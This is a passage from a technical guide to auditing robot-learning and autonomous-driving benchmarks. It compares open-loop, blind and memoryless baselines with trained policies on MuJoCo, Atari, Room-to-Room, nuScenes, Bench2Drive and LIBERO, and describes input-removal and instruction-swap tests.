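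Raffin and colleagues searched for the oscillators' parameters with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that needs only the total reward of each episode. The search has only 3 free parameters for Swimmer, 7 for Hopper, 19 each for HalfCheetah and Walker, and 25 for Ant. On average, the oscillators had 800 times fewer parameters than the networks trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and 27,000 times fewer than those trained with SAC, a stronger one. One million simulation steps on HalfCheetah took two minutes with the oscillators on an ordinary processor, compared with 30 minutes with SAC on a graphics processor.

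The table gives average scores over ten training runs. DDPG is an older deep reinforcement-learning algorithm. The random-search column shows results for the linear method of Mania and colleagues from the previous section. Every method had a budget of one million steps, except the oscillators in the last column, which had three million.

| Task | SAC | PPO | DDPG | Random search | Oscillators | Oscillators, triple budget |
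|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 796 | 265 | 1,241 | 1,235 | 2,130 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 1,770 | 11,267 | 2,195 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,240 | 2,538 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 334 | 25 | 267 | 356 | 357 |
| Walker | 3,192 | 1,817 | 563 | 444 | 1,508 | 2,500 |

PPO has the same average and the same standard error on Hopper and Walker, which may be a copying slip in the paper.

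The oscillators beat every learning algorithm on Swimmer, so no score on that task is evidence of feedback. At equal budgets, they also beat PPO on Ant and HalfCheetah. On the four tasks other than Swimmer, they reached only between 23% and 47% of SAC's score, and SAC's lead there may well depend on sensing.

Most of the oscillators' Ant score at the smaller budget could come from not falling over. Ant's reward, like Humanoid's, includes a bonus for staying upright, and standing still earns about 1,000, only a little less than the oscillators' 1,235. When Raffin and colleagues removed the phase shifts so that all the joints moved in time with each other, Ant still scored 1,167. Swimmer, whose reward has no bonus for staying upright, fell from 356 to −119, so its result depends on a coordinated rhythm.

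The baseline also isn't fully open-loop. A proportional-derivative (PD) controller turns each target angle into a torque:

torque = k_p (target angle − measured angle) − k_d × measured angular velocity

The PD controller uses feedback, because its torque depends on where the joint actually is. The oscillators ignore the body's height, tilt and speed, but each joint still corrects its own position. Raffin and colleagues count the controller as part of the environment, since real robots usually accept position commands. They observe that the torques looked periodic and suggest that more oscillators could replace the controller, but leave that to future work. To test whether the gaits need any feedback at all, an auditor can record the torques from one good episode and replay them in new episodes. Until someone runs that test, the result shows only that these gaits need no feedback about the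 body as a whole.

The oscillators also worked outside the simulator. Raffin and colleagues trained SAC and the oscillators in simulation to move a cat-sized, four-legged robot with springs between its motors and legs forward, then ran each on the real robot for ten episodes. SAC's speed fell from 0.81 metres per second in simulation to 0.04 on the robot, where its rapid, jerky commands did not transfer. The oscillators' speed fell from 0.55 to 0.36, which was still the fastest walk anyone had recorded for that robot. The researchers deliberately trained without randomised physics and other common aids to transfer, so the comparison is little guide to how well reinforcement learning can do with them. But the oscillators' speed on the real robot makes it unlikely that they succeeded only by exploiting a quirk of the simulator.

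### Memorised play in Atari games

The Arcade Learning Environment, the standard collection of Atari games for testing game-playing agents, is a well-known example of a benchmark that rewarded blind play. It was originally deterministic, so pressing the same buttons on the same frames from the same start always produced the same game. A program could therefore search for a good sequence of button presses, store it and repeat it without using screen input. One such program, the Brute, scored well against learning agents that used it.

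An early fix was to start each episode with a random number of frames, usually up to 30, in which the agent does nothing. That creates only a few dozen different starts, which a program can memorise. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2018) recommended sticky actions instead. On every frame, with probability 0.25, the game ignores the agent's new choice and repeats the previous action. An agent that watches the screen can notice this and adjust, but one that replays a stored sequence cannot.

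Sticky actions most disrupt sequences that change buttons often. A sequence with k changes runs exactly as stored with probability 0.75^k, which is 5.6% for 10 changes and less than one in a million for 50. If exact timing matters, the score falls sharply. Sticky actions are less effective in tasks that tolerate errors, where an occasional repeated action might barely affect a self-stabilising rhythm. They also do not stop an agent from memorising what to press when it sees a familiar screen. A designer who adds sticky actions should run the fixed-sequence search again and report the new floor.

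### Replaying recorded episodes

In robot manipulation, searching for a fixed action sequence takes a lot of compute, but the benchmark's own demonstrations provide thousands of candidates. Replaying a demonstration's actions from its own starting state is, by itself, little evidence about whether the task needs feedback. In a deterministic simulator, every successful episode succeeds again when replayed this way, even on cart-pole, because the actions were chosen using feedback in the original episode and already fit that exact start.

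Replays from the recorded start are more informative when the simulator cannot reproduce an episode exactly. In *DexArena*, Ping, Hu and colleagues (2026) had people wearing virtual-reality headsets and gloves steer simulated robot hands through 30 household and workshop tasks. They then replayed all 4,112 accepted episodes in a fresh copy of the simulator, and 3,222 (78%) succeeded. The simulator could restore the positions of the robot and the objects but not its internal record of the contacts between them, so the replays began to drift almost at once. A fixed sequence of actions could not correct this drift as a person would have.

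| Type of task | Replays that succeeded | Lowest and highest task |
|---|---|---|
| Opening and closing | 98% | 93% to 100% |
| Twisting and screwing | 87% | 73% to 96% |
| Grasping and placement | 84% | 74% to 94% |
| Pressing | 83% | 39% to 100% |
| Scooping and pouring | 74% | 38% to 94% |
| Insertion and assembly | 65% | 58% to 80% |

The percentages for each type give every task equal weight. Tasks where the hand touched the object for more of the time tended to replay worse (rank correlation −0.58). Scooping a tomato onto a plate succeeded in 38% of replays and dispensing liquid from a pipette in 39%, while opening a drawer or pressing a blender's button never failed. Even tiny errors usually ruin a fixed sequence for scooping the tomato, so succeeding at that task across many episodes probably requires feedback. The test doesn't show whether opening the drawer requires it.

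The overall success rate depends on how one averages, because the tasks that replayed badly also had the most recorded episodes. It is 84% when all 30 tasks are weighted equally. For the public dataset, Ping and colleagues chose 100 episodes per task from those that had replayed successfully, so an auditor who repeats the test on that dataset should expect a result close to 100%.

Trained policies can also score below these rates. When the task was plugging in a charger, replays succeeded 62% of the time, and the best of six trained policies succeeded 16% of the time. But Ping and colleagues replayed each episode only from the state its actions were made for, while the policies faced new arrangements. An auditor would still need to compare the policies with replays from new arrangements.

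The auditor collects a set of successful episodes and a set of fresh official starts, then replays the recorded actions of each episode from every start. A recording's average success over the starts is its open-loop score. As with guessed networks, the score reported for the best recording should come from another fresh set of starts. It also helps to plot success against the distance between the object positions in the recorded episode and those in the new start. If a benchmark moves its objects by less than the gripper can tolerate, a recording will succeed from nearly every start.

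### One look, then a replay

A replay can also start from a single camera image of the scene. *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this on a real robot arm. Given the image and an instruction, the system picks the stored demonstration that best matches the instruction's wording and the object's shape and pose. It works out how the object has moved since that demonstration, brings the gripper to the corresponding position, and replays the recorded gripper velocities without taking another image.

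The robot succeeded in 78.25% of attempts across 1,000 tasks, with one demonstration for each. It succeeded in 68% of attempts on 100 further tasks with objects it had no demonstration for. Its success rates for wiping, stirring, placing and grasping, which tolerate small errors, were all above 80%. In smaller controlled experiments, the system with three demonstrations per task did better than every alternative Dreczkowski and colleagues tried, including a single neural network that kept observing throughout and had 50 demonstrations per task. That network was still improving quickly at 50 demonstrations, and they expect it to overtake the system with enough data.

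The failures occurred where feedback would be expected to matter. Pushing a plug into a socket or hanging up a small key needs millimetre accuracy, and the replay could not correct errors left over from the alignment. Folding cloth and sliding a book under the flap of a backpack depend on how the material deforms. Yet about two-thirds of the failures on the 1,000 tasks arose from the initial observation, when the system chose the wrong demonstration (22.3%), misidentified the object's outline (19.5%) or misjudged its pose (23.9%). In another 20.2%, the robot held a tool or object differently than in the demonstration. A policy that kept observing the scene might have recovered from some of these errors.

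Most of these tasks need vision because the objects moved around the table and the robot had to find them, but many do not need it during the interaction itself. An auditor should therefore separate these two uses of vision, which people often conflate. A high score on grasping or wiping is evidence that a policy located the object, but weak evidence that it corrected its movements along the way. The replay-after-alignment system is a suitable minimum baseline for testing whether a policy makes such corrections.

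### Cutting or delaying the sensors

The third test cuts off sensor input to a successful trained policy. Suppose a cart-pole controller holds the pole to within about 0.01 radians, and the auditor removes its sensors from step 250. If the observations freeze, a policy without memory repeats the same push and the pole falls in about nine steps. It falls that quickly partly because the frozen observations are false, so the policy keeps correcting a lean that no longer exists.

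A fairer version of the test replays the policy's own actions. The auditor saves the simulator's state at step 250, lets the policy finish and records its pushes. Then the auditor restores the saved state, tilts the pole by a further 0.01 radians and replays the recorded pushes. By the growth formula, the pole now lasts about 49 steps and falls near step 300. The sensors have to be cut early enough for errors to grow. A cut at step 460 would reveal nothing, since the episode would end before the pole fell.

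The auditor can make the test graded by delaying each observation by d steps and raising d until the success rate drops. On cart-pole, an error doubles during a nine-step delay, before the controller can respond to it. In tasks with moving objects, a delay can also mimic the effect of misjudging an object's speed. A policy trained without delays may fail because they are unfamiliar, so a claim about the task itself requires retraining the policy with the delay.

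The sensor tests by Raffin and colleagues show how a failure can mislead. They corrupted the first number in the observation and left the rest intact, adding random noise in some runs and fixing the number at 0 or 5 in others. SAC's performance fell sharply, and PPO and random search also got worse, though less so. The oscillators were unaffected because they read none of the observations. But when random 5-newton pushes struck the body about 50 times per episode, the oscillators' performance fell too, because they could not respond to the pushes.

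A drop in performance after a sensor fails, as in the first result, is evidence that the policy uses the sensor. Only a search for policies without the sensor can establish whether the task requires it. When Raffin and colleagues trained SAC with noise on the same input, it learned to ignore that input and still performed well, so the original policy had relied on it unnecessarily.

### Policies that look only now and then

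Many current robot policies use feedback only intermittently. They predict a sequence of future actions, called a chunk, and execute the first part of it before taking a new observation. The number of actions executed between observations is the execution horizon. In DexArena, for example, Diffusion Policy executes four actions (0.2 seconds) between observations, and the VLA GR00T executes eight (0.4 seconds). Some published policies go as long as a second without a new observation.

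No fixed sequence of actions can solve cart-pole, but a policy can still act for short periods without new observations. Over 15 steps an error grows by a factor of about 3, so a lean of 1° becomes 3°, which is still easy to correct at the next observation. For a policy that outputs actions in chunks, it is useful to measure how often it needs a new observation. The auditor can do this by keeping the weights fixed and raising the execution horizon, the number of actions executed between observations, from one upwards.

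Success can rise with the horizon even when feedback helps, because the demonstrator may have acted on information the policy does not see. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) trained policies that saw only the two most recent frames on four simulated tasks, including assembling furniture and meshing gears. With human demonstrations, success rose at first as the horizon grew and then fell. With scripted demonstrators whose actions depended only on what those frames showed, success was highest when the policy received a new observation after every action, and it fell almost steadily as the horizon grew.

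People rely on memory when they demonstrate a task. They may pause, or align a part three times before inserting it. Two frames of history don't show how long a policy has paused or how many times it has tried, so it hovers over the part and repeats the alignment until time runs out. Executing a long sequence of actions without new observations gets it past this point. When Zeng and colleagues added such pauses and repetitions to the scripted furniture demonstrations, the rise and fall returned.

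Giving the policy a longer history removed most of the benefit of acting without feedback. The table shows results for two real-world tasks that use two robot arms, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a tight plastic bag, with 20 trials per setting.

| Frames of history | Pill, look every 2 actions | Pill, every 8 | Paper, every 2 | Paper, every 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
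| 2 | 50% | 75% | 60% | 80% |
| 8 | 90% | 60% | 85% | 55% |

With 20 trials, the 95% intervals are wide, running from 70% to 97% for the 90% result and from 53% to 89% for the 75% result. But the reversal appears in both tasks, and Zeng and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation. An auditor who tested only the policies with two frames would have concluded that these tasks favour acting without feedback. The policies with eight frames did better when they received new observations more often, which makes sense when the robot must stop tipping as soon as one pill falls.

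The amount of training data can also distort the test. On the furniture task, with only 100 scripted demonstrations, the best horizon was four actions even though the demonstrator needed no memory. With 200 or more demonstrations, the advantage of longer blind runs largely disappeared. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to errors that build up when a policy reaches states its training data did not cover, and each extra decision is another chance for such an error.

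An auditor should report the execution horizon in seconds next to every score and repeat the sweep with a policy that has a longer history. If success stays high with only one observation per episode, the task needs at most one observation. If success falls as the time between observations increases, the policy benefits from feedback, but this test can't identify which input supplies it.

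## Retraining with an input removed

A task can require feedback without requiring every sensor. To find out whether a benchmark requires a camera, an auditor trains a policy that never receives images, tunes it as carefully as one that receives every input, and compares their scores. If the scores are close, a high score on that benchmark is no evidence that a policy uses images.

The auditor runs the test in this order:

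1. *Remove the input from the first training step.* The auditor either builds the network without it or replaces it with zeros, which keeps the network's size the same.
2. *Look for leaks.* Another input may carry the same information.
3. *Tune the reduced policy separately.* It gets as many runs as the full policy had, because the settings that suit one may not suit the other.
4. *Remove inputs together as well as singly.* If two inputs are redundant, removing either one costs nothing, and only removing both shows that the task needs one of them.

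The score of the best policy trained without an input is the baseline for any claim about that input. Jiang and colleagues run this type of test on LIBERO with a probe that has no language encoder.

Masking an input to a trained policy tests only that policy, as with the corrupted sensor in Raffin and colleagues' SAC runs. The result is also hard to interpret, because a network that was never trained on black images may process one as an unfamiliar scene rather than as missing information.

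### Navigation and questions without sight

Blind baselines first drew attention in navigation. In the Room-to-Room task, an agent receives a route in English, such as "walk past the bar and turn right", and moves through photographs of real houses. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, used the published model's code to retrain it with images, language or both set to zero. Every version still received its own previous action and a signal showing which moves were possible and which were blocked, for example by a wall.

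The models were trained in two ways. Under teacher forcing, the agent follows the recorded route during training regardless of what it predicts. Under student forcing, it chooses its own moves and learns which action would lead back to the shortest path. The table gives success rates in houses seen during training and in new houses. The simple program picks a random direction and walks up to five steps.

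| Inputs | Teacher forcing, seen | Teacher forcing, new | Student forcing, seen | Student forcing, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and language | 27.1% | 19.6% | 38.6% | 21.8% |
| Language only | 23.0% | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| Images only | 21.2% | 16.6% | 30.6% | 13.3% |
| Neither | 18.5% | 17.1% | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Simple program | 15.9% | 16.3% | 15.9% | 16.3% |

In new houses, the blind agent beat the full model under teacher forcing but clearly lost under student forcing. An auditor who trained only with student forcing would therefore have reported a floor of 13.9%, or 16.3% with the simple program. The floor should be the score of the best blind policy under any training method, which here is 22.1%. Neither full model exceeded that by a useful margin in new houses. Images did help in familiar houses, where the full model's 38.6% was well above the best blind result.

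Even the agent with neither images nor language beat the simple program under teacher forcing. Routes in the training data have regular shapes. For example, people rarely turn left immediately after turning right, and an agent can learn to walk forward for a typical number of steps.

In embodied question answering, an agent in a simulated house has to find an object and then answer a question about it, such as its color. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) tested programs that read the question but never enter the house. One of these programs finds the same question in the training data, or the question with the most words in common, and gives that question's most frequent answer. It scored 48.45%. The best navigating agent at the time scored 53.58% when it started 10 steps from the object, but 46.21% from 30 steps and 44.32% from 50. Always giving the most common answer in the whole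 dataset scored 17.15%, so the program was exploiting links between particular questions and answers. All but 6 of the 933 test questions also appeared in the training set.

A sighted model's adjusted score depends on the choice of floor. Thomason and colleagues gave a question-answering model the last five images from a perfect route to the object, and it scored 64.0% on an expanded version of the dataset. Always giving the most common answer scored 19.8%, and using that as the floor gives the model an adjusted score of 0.55. Their language-only model scored 48.8%, and using that as the floor lowers the adjusted score to 0.30.

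The 2019 reply *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* points out that the question-only program gives the best answers but navigates at random, while the other agents navigate much better. The paper takes this as support for those agents' answers. The result shows that they can navigate, but a benchmark that scores only answers does not measure this ability, so answering and navigation need separate baselines.

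IQUAD, another question-answering benchmark that Thomason and colleagues examined, passed the test. It places objects at random so that the same question has different answers in different rooms. In new rooms, the full model scored 88.3%, compared with 41.7% for the language-only model and 43.5% for the image-only model. Always guessing the most common answer also scored 41.7%.

### Driving on the car's own motion

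A similar problem affected nuScenes, a dataset of about 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. A model receives one moment of a recording and predicts the car's path over the next few seconds. The main score is the average distance between the predicted path and the one the human driver took. Researchers call this open-loop evaluation because the predictions never move the car.

In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network, AD-MLP, without camera or laser-scanner data. Its input is 21 numbers that encode position and heading at four past moments, current velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. It has about 283,000 weights, calculated from the layer sizes. Its average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, which builds a map of the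 surroundings from camera images.

The command leaks part of the answer, because it is set to "left" if the recorded car moves more than 2 metres to the left within the next three seconds. But without the command, AD-MLP's error was only 0.35 metres, still slightly below VAD's. The error was 0.49 metres with neither the command nor the velocity, and 0.97 metres with the past path alone.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, objected that the past path also comes from the human driver and that the competing models did not use it. They retrained the network without this input, calling the new version Ego-MLP, and scored all the models with the same code. UniAD is another camera-based model. The last column shows how often a predicted path crosses the edge of the road, a measure Li and colleagues added.

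| Policy | Average error | Hits another road user | Crosses the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| The same VAD, images blanked after training | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD trained without own motion | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| Ego-MLP, own motion and command | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
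| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

VAD with its images blanked has an error of 0.46 metres, while Ego-MLP, which also lacks images, has an error of 0.35 metres. Masking alone would have overestimated the lowest error a blind policy can reach. It did show how little this VAD relied on its cameras, since its object detection failed completely while its planned path barely changed. Halving its speed input raised the error to 3.19 metres.

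A blind policy can score well against a recording because the inputs often reveal what the driver will do next. About 74% of nuScenes is straight driving, where the car's current motion nearly determines its next few seconds. In harder scenes, the human driver has already reacted to the road, and the inputs include that reaction. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and braking steadily at 2 metres per second squared for a red light. Three seconds later it has covered 30 − ½ × 2 × 3² = 21 metres. A blind policy that receives the acceleration gets this exactly right without knowing about the light. Each new prediction starts from the human's recorded path, so errors never build up. Scoring against a recording also penalises safe paths that the human did not take.

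Designers can remove some of these easy cases. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that simulates each planned path for four seconds and scores collisions, leaving the road, progress and comfort. On unfiltered recordings, a car that kept its speed and heading scored 79%, compared with 91% for the human driver. The designers then dropped every scene in which that car scored above 80%, as well as scenes with a poor human score. On the remaining scenes, the car scored 22% and the human driver 95%.

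The filter largely caused that fall by selecting scenes on which this same policy did badly. A policy trained without camera input is a fairer check. *Driving on Registers* (2026) lists a network that uses only the car's own motion and command at 65.6 on the filtered test, and its own best camera model at 94.6. Cameras therefore matter on this benchmark, but a policy can get about two-thirds of the points without them. UniAD's published score of 83.4 is 88% of the human score of 95, but if the blind network's score is treated as zero and the human's as one, UniAD scores (83.4 − 65.6)/(95 − 65.6) = 0.61.

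The blind network, AD-MLP, fails in closed loop. On Bench2Drive's 220 simulated routes, each about 150 metres long with one dangerous situation, it gets a driving score of 18.05 out of 100 and completes no route successfully, according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026). That paper's own model scores 86.97 and succeeds on about 72% of routes. Low error on recordings is a poor guide to these scores. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between recording error and driving score across seven methods, but the figures in its table give −0.14. A reliable guide would give a value near −1. NAVSIM's score was a much better guide, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight methods.

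But a car can probably score more than 18 without sensor data. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) tested a car that ignores all sensor data, drives at a constant 5 metres per second and steers towards the next point on the route. On Dev10, a ten-route subset of Bench2Drive, it scored 48.57, compared with 53.42 for UniAD and 52.37 for VAD. It succeeded on two routes, and the trained models succeeded on three each. The scoring formula helps to explain the blind car's high score. It multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light, so a car that commits both offences once and still completes the route scores 42.

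UniAD's small lead also depended on the benchmark's default controller, which often replaced a model's steering with an angle towards the route point. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues disabled this override, UniAD's score dropped to 19.76, far below the blind car's, while VAD's stayed at 52.49. Running a benchmark in closed loop doesn't by itself make the cameras necessary. The best recent models score above 80 on all 220 routes, which looks like a large margin, but an auditor should run the constant-speed car on the same routes before using its score as a floor.

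### Robots without memory

Memory is harder to isolate because the current view often contains traces of the past. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) define a task as dependent on memory if two different histories can lead to views that look the same but require different actions. By this definition, a long task does not necessarily depend on memory.

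*Remember what you did?* (2026) makes the cleanest comparison because it changes only the memory. It compares Diffusion Policy with a version that has the same action-generating part plus a compressed record of its earlier actions, on variants of the Push-T task with 50 trials each.

| Task | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Push one block to its place | 94% | 98% |
| Visit three goals, none twice | 56% | 94% |
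| Swap two blocks | 74% | 94% |
| Swap two blocks, placement shuffled | 48% | 92% |
| Find the one clear track of three, trying none twice | 62% | 90% |

The policies with and without memory do about equally well on the ordinary task, which serves as a control. Memory helps on the other tasks, but the policy without it still scores far above zero. On the track task, a policy without memory that picks one of the three tracks at random each time would succeed with probability 1/3 on the first try, 2/3 × 1/3 on the second, and 2/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 on the third, for a total of 17/27, or 63%. The measured 62% is about what guessing would produce, although the match could be a coincidence.

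On seven three-dimensional tasks, the average rose from 40.9% to 64.3% with memory. Most of the evidence for memory comes from particular tasks. Swapping two blocks rose from 18% to 86%, while finding the one unlocked door out of three fell from 54% to 50%. MemoryVLA, a different policy with memory, averaged only 5.7%, but it differs from Diffusion Policy in many other ways, so comparing the two doesn't show that memory does harm.

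Results on HIDE, the 15-task benchmark that Shi and colleagues built around their definition, show why an auditor should check each task separately. Across the benchmark, the SAM2Act policy averaged 42.7% without memory and 51.2% with a memory bank, while Shi and colleagues' own memory policy averaged 62.9%. Yet SAM2Act without memory solved one of the recall tasks in every episode, so success on that task is not evidence of recall. On a task that requires a set number of button presses, another memoryless policy scored 68%, more than twice the score of SAM2Act with its memory bank.

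If the best score among the eight memoryless policies is used as the floor for each task, the average floor is 55.2%. This is somewhat too high, because choosing the highest of eight scores favors lucky runs, and each task appears to have only 25 episodes. Even so, little of the 62.9% average is evidence of memory. The clearest evidence of memory comes from swapping pegs, where the best memoryless policy scored 16% and the best memory policy scored 92%.

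In *MomentMem*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed nine tasks around details that are visible only briefly, such as the spot where a light flashed. Their policy averaged 49.9%, and the strongest alternative averaged 18.2%. One task is to open whichever of two drawers matches a pattern seen earlier, so a robot that can open drawers but remembers nothing should get about half of those episodes right. Interpreting the average therefore requires knowing the guessing rate for each task.

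### When removing an input helps

A policy sometimes does better in closed loop when it is retrained without one of its inputs. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes this as causal confusion and gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes.

1. A driver sees a pedestrian and brakes. One frame later the dashboard light comes on, and it stays on until one frame after the driver releases the pedal.
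2. A recording of 1,000 frames contains ten such stops. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it. That makes 20 errors, so the rule is 98% accurate.
3. A rule based on the road has to recognise pedestrians, traffic lights and other cars. If a network manages this with 95% accuracy, training will favour the dashboard light.
4. Testing on other recordings does not reveal the problem, because the human driver is still operating the brake and the light.
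5. In closed loop, the policy operates the brake. The light is off at the start, so the policy does not brake, so the light never comes on. The car does not stop for the pedestrian.
6. With the dashboard covered during training, the network has to learn from the road. It predicts the recordings less accurately, at 95%, but it brakes for pedestrians.

Only retraining shows that the task can be learned without the light. Masking the light in the finished policy would not have shown this, because a policy that brakes only when it sees the light would never brake.

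In tests on a few control tasks and Atari games, De Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the observations. Imitators given this extra input performed worse than those without it. The researchers also cite earlier driving results in which a network given past frames predicted recorded actions better than one given only the current frame, but drove shorter distances between failures and collided more often.

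Past frames can replace the brake light because they show what the driver was just doing. If two successive images are identical, the car was standing still, and in the recordings a stationary car usually stays stationary for the next frame. A policy that learns this may never set off. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), Wen, Lin and colleagues used the term "copycats" for policies that repeat the expert's last action. Their remedy keeps the history but trains the policy against a second network, which is trained to recover the last action from the policy's internal representation, so that the policy learns to discard that information. Removing the history would also stop the copying, but the policy would lose other information, such as the speed of other objects. Zeng and colleagues' robots, for example, did better with eight frames than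 with two when they took new observations often.

An easily used input can also keep a network from learning much from a harder one. When Li and colleagues added the car's own motion to a simple camera model, its error on nuScenes fell from 0.55 to 0.35 metres and training converged very quickly. But the model's image features were active mainly close to the car, often behind it, and Li and colleagues concluded that the model had learned almost nothing useful from the cameras. If an auditor finds that adding an input lowers the error on recordings but also lowers the closed-loop score, the policy is probably using that input as a shortcut.

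### What the reduced policy's score leaves open

A failed probe does not prove that no shortcut exists. On Bench2Drive, a hand-written rule scored nearly 50 on the ten-route subset after AD-MLP's score of 18 had suggested that driving without sensors was hopeless. The three-goal task may also have a shortcut that the probe missed. A policy without memory could push the block around a fixed circuit, from the first goal to the second to the third, using only the block's current position. The memoryless imitator scored 56%, perhaps because its demonstrations visited the goals in varying orders. A policy trained by reinforcement learning or written by hand might follow the circuit instead.

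An average can also hide cases where an input matters. When Li and colleagues added a map-reading component to their camera model, the overall share of predicted paths that hit another road user rose from 0.59% to 0.89%. On turns it fell from 2.25% to 0.78%, but turns make up only about 13% of the test. Before concluding that an input is useless, the auditor should score the model separately on situations where a skilled policy would need it.

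A policy that succeeds with an input removed may have learned a real skill that doesn't need that input. The blind agent in the Room-to-Room houses followed directions by judging how far people usually walk and noticing when a wall blocked its way. Its score shows that an agent can succeed there without sight, but not that it ignores the instructions. A robot without memory that leaves each empty drawer open can see which drawers it has yet to search. It solves the search by using the open drawers as a record, so a designer who wants to test internal memory has to make the drawers close again.

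## Changing what a trained policy sees or is told

Users often want to know whether a particular trained policy relies on a shortcut. An auditor can test this by changing the policy's inputs or surroundings while keeping its weights fixed, as in the swapped-instruction test on LIBERO's Object suite. Retraining a model without an input instead tests whether the benchmark can be solved without that input.

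### Two halves of a fair test

A fair test of a trained policy needs both changes that should alter its action and changes that should not, because a policy that ignores an input will pass any test in which changing that input should make no difference. A robot that puts a bowl on a plate should make the same movement when the light is dimmer or the request is reworded as "set the bowl down on the plate". It should move differently if the request names the stove instead of the plate, or if someone has moved the bowl.

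Suppose two policies each put the bowl on the plate in 95% of episodes, and still do when an auditor rewords the request. The auditor then asks them to put the bowl on the stove. One does so in 90% of episodes, while the other still puts it on the plate in 95%. Only the change of task distinguishes the two policies, so an auditor who had stopped after rewording the request might have concluded that both understood language.

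With A as the scene's usual task and B as another task that is possible in the same scene, the instruction's effect is

effect = P(policy does B | told B) − P(policy does B | told A)

This measure is close to 1 for a policy that follows the request and 0 for one that ignores it. Calculating it requires checking for both tasks in every episode, because a check for B alone records the same failure whether the arm does A perfectly or flails about.

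### Changes that keep the task the same

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed seven things about LIBERO's scenes and instructions, one at a time, and tested ten VLAs, counting variants. The table gives success rates for OpenVLA-OFT and π0, the predecessor of π0.5. The last column gives the average drop in success rate across all ten models.

| Change | Should the arm's movement change? | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | Average drop |
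|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 97.1% | 94.2% | |
| Background textures | No | 92.4% | 78.5% | 23 points |
| Wording of the instruction | No | 81.5% | 61.0% | 25 points |
| Lighting | No | 85.8% | 79.6% | 30 points |
| Object layout | Sometimes | 77.1% | 70.4% | 30 points |
| Image noise | No | 76.7% | 79.4% | 40 points |
| Arm's starting pose | Yes, at first | 37.2% | 6.6% | 60 points |
| Camera position | No | 59.7% | 15.8% | 62 points |

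The layout test sometimes adds irrelevant objects and sometimes moves the target, and a fair test needs both changes. When Fei and colleagues separated the two, the performance of five of the models fell little with extra objects but much more when the target moved.

New wording did the second-least damage of the seven changes, largely because the wording had little effect on what the models did. To check whether the models understood the requests, Fei and colleagues changed both the request and the success check to another object in the same scene, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. Success fell nearly to zero, and the arm usually still went on to fetch the original object.

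*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the objects' appearance and positions, the wording of the instructions, the task and the surroundings. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 had scored above 90% on the official tests. When objects moved or the task changed slightly, their success rate fell to 0.0% in many cases, even when the new task used only parts of the training tasks. Rewording the instructions and recoloring the objects lowered success less.

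Videos of single episodes suggest why. The arm made almost the same movement when Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx". When they put a can of alphabet soup where the dressing had stood, the arm fetched the soup. When they left the spot empty, it closed its gripper on air. A policy that was looking for the dressing would have acted differently in at least one of these cases. However, these examples were chosen to illustrate a failure, and they come from a task in the Object suite, where the scene alone identifies the task.

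Newer models lose far less under harmless changes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a policy that averages 87.8% across the seven changes in LIBERO-Plus, compared with 98.2% on the original scenes, and reaches 96.2% when the arm starts in a different pose. Its 91.2% under new wording is better than any result in the 2025 table, but a policy with no access to language could in principle match it on the suites where the scene alone reveals the task. A high score on reworded requests is evidence of understanding only in scenes where a different request would produce a different action.

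### Taking the instruction away

Removing an instruction's meaning is a less precise test than swapping the instruction for a different one. A policy that needs the instruction should fail, but a policy can also fail because its training included no sentences without useful content. Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, replaced every LIBERO instruction with "do something". π0's average success rate fell from 94% to 26% and π0.5's from 95% to 47%, though results varied widely between the suites.

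In *When Does Language Matter?*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2026) translated the instructions into nine other languages. A translation keeps the meaning, so it counts as a harmless change, but for a policy fine-tuned on English it may be close to noise. The table combines these results with those of Xie and Alanwar, who scrambled or deleted the text. The OpenVLA-OFT policy in the top row was trained on all four suites together.

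| Policy and instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, gibberish or nothing (Xie and Alanwar) | 82–86% | 100% | 10% | Not tested |
| OpenVLA-OFT, nine other languages (Dong and colleagues) | 49–64% | 73–98% | 6–15% | 65–84% |
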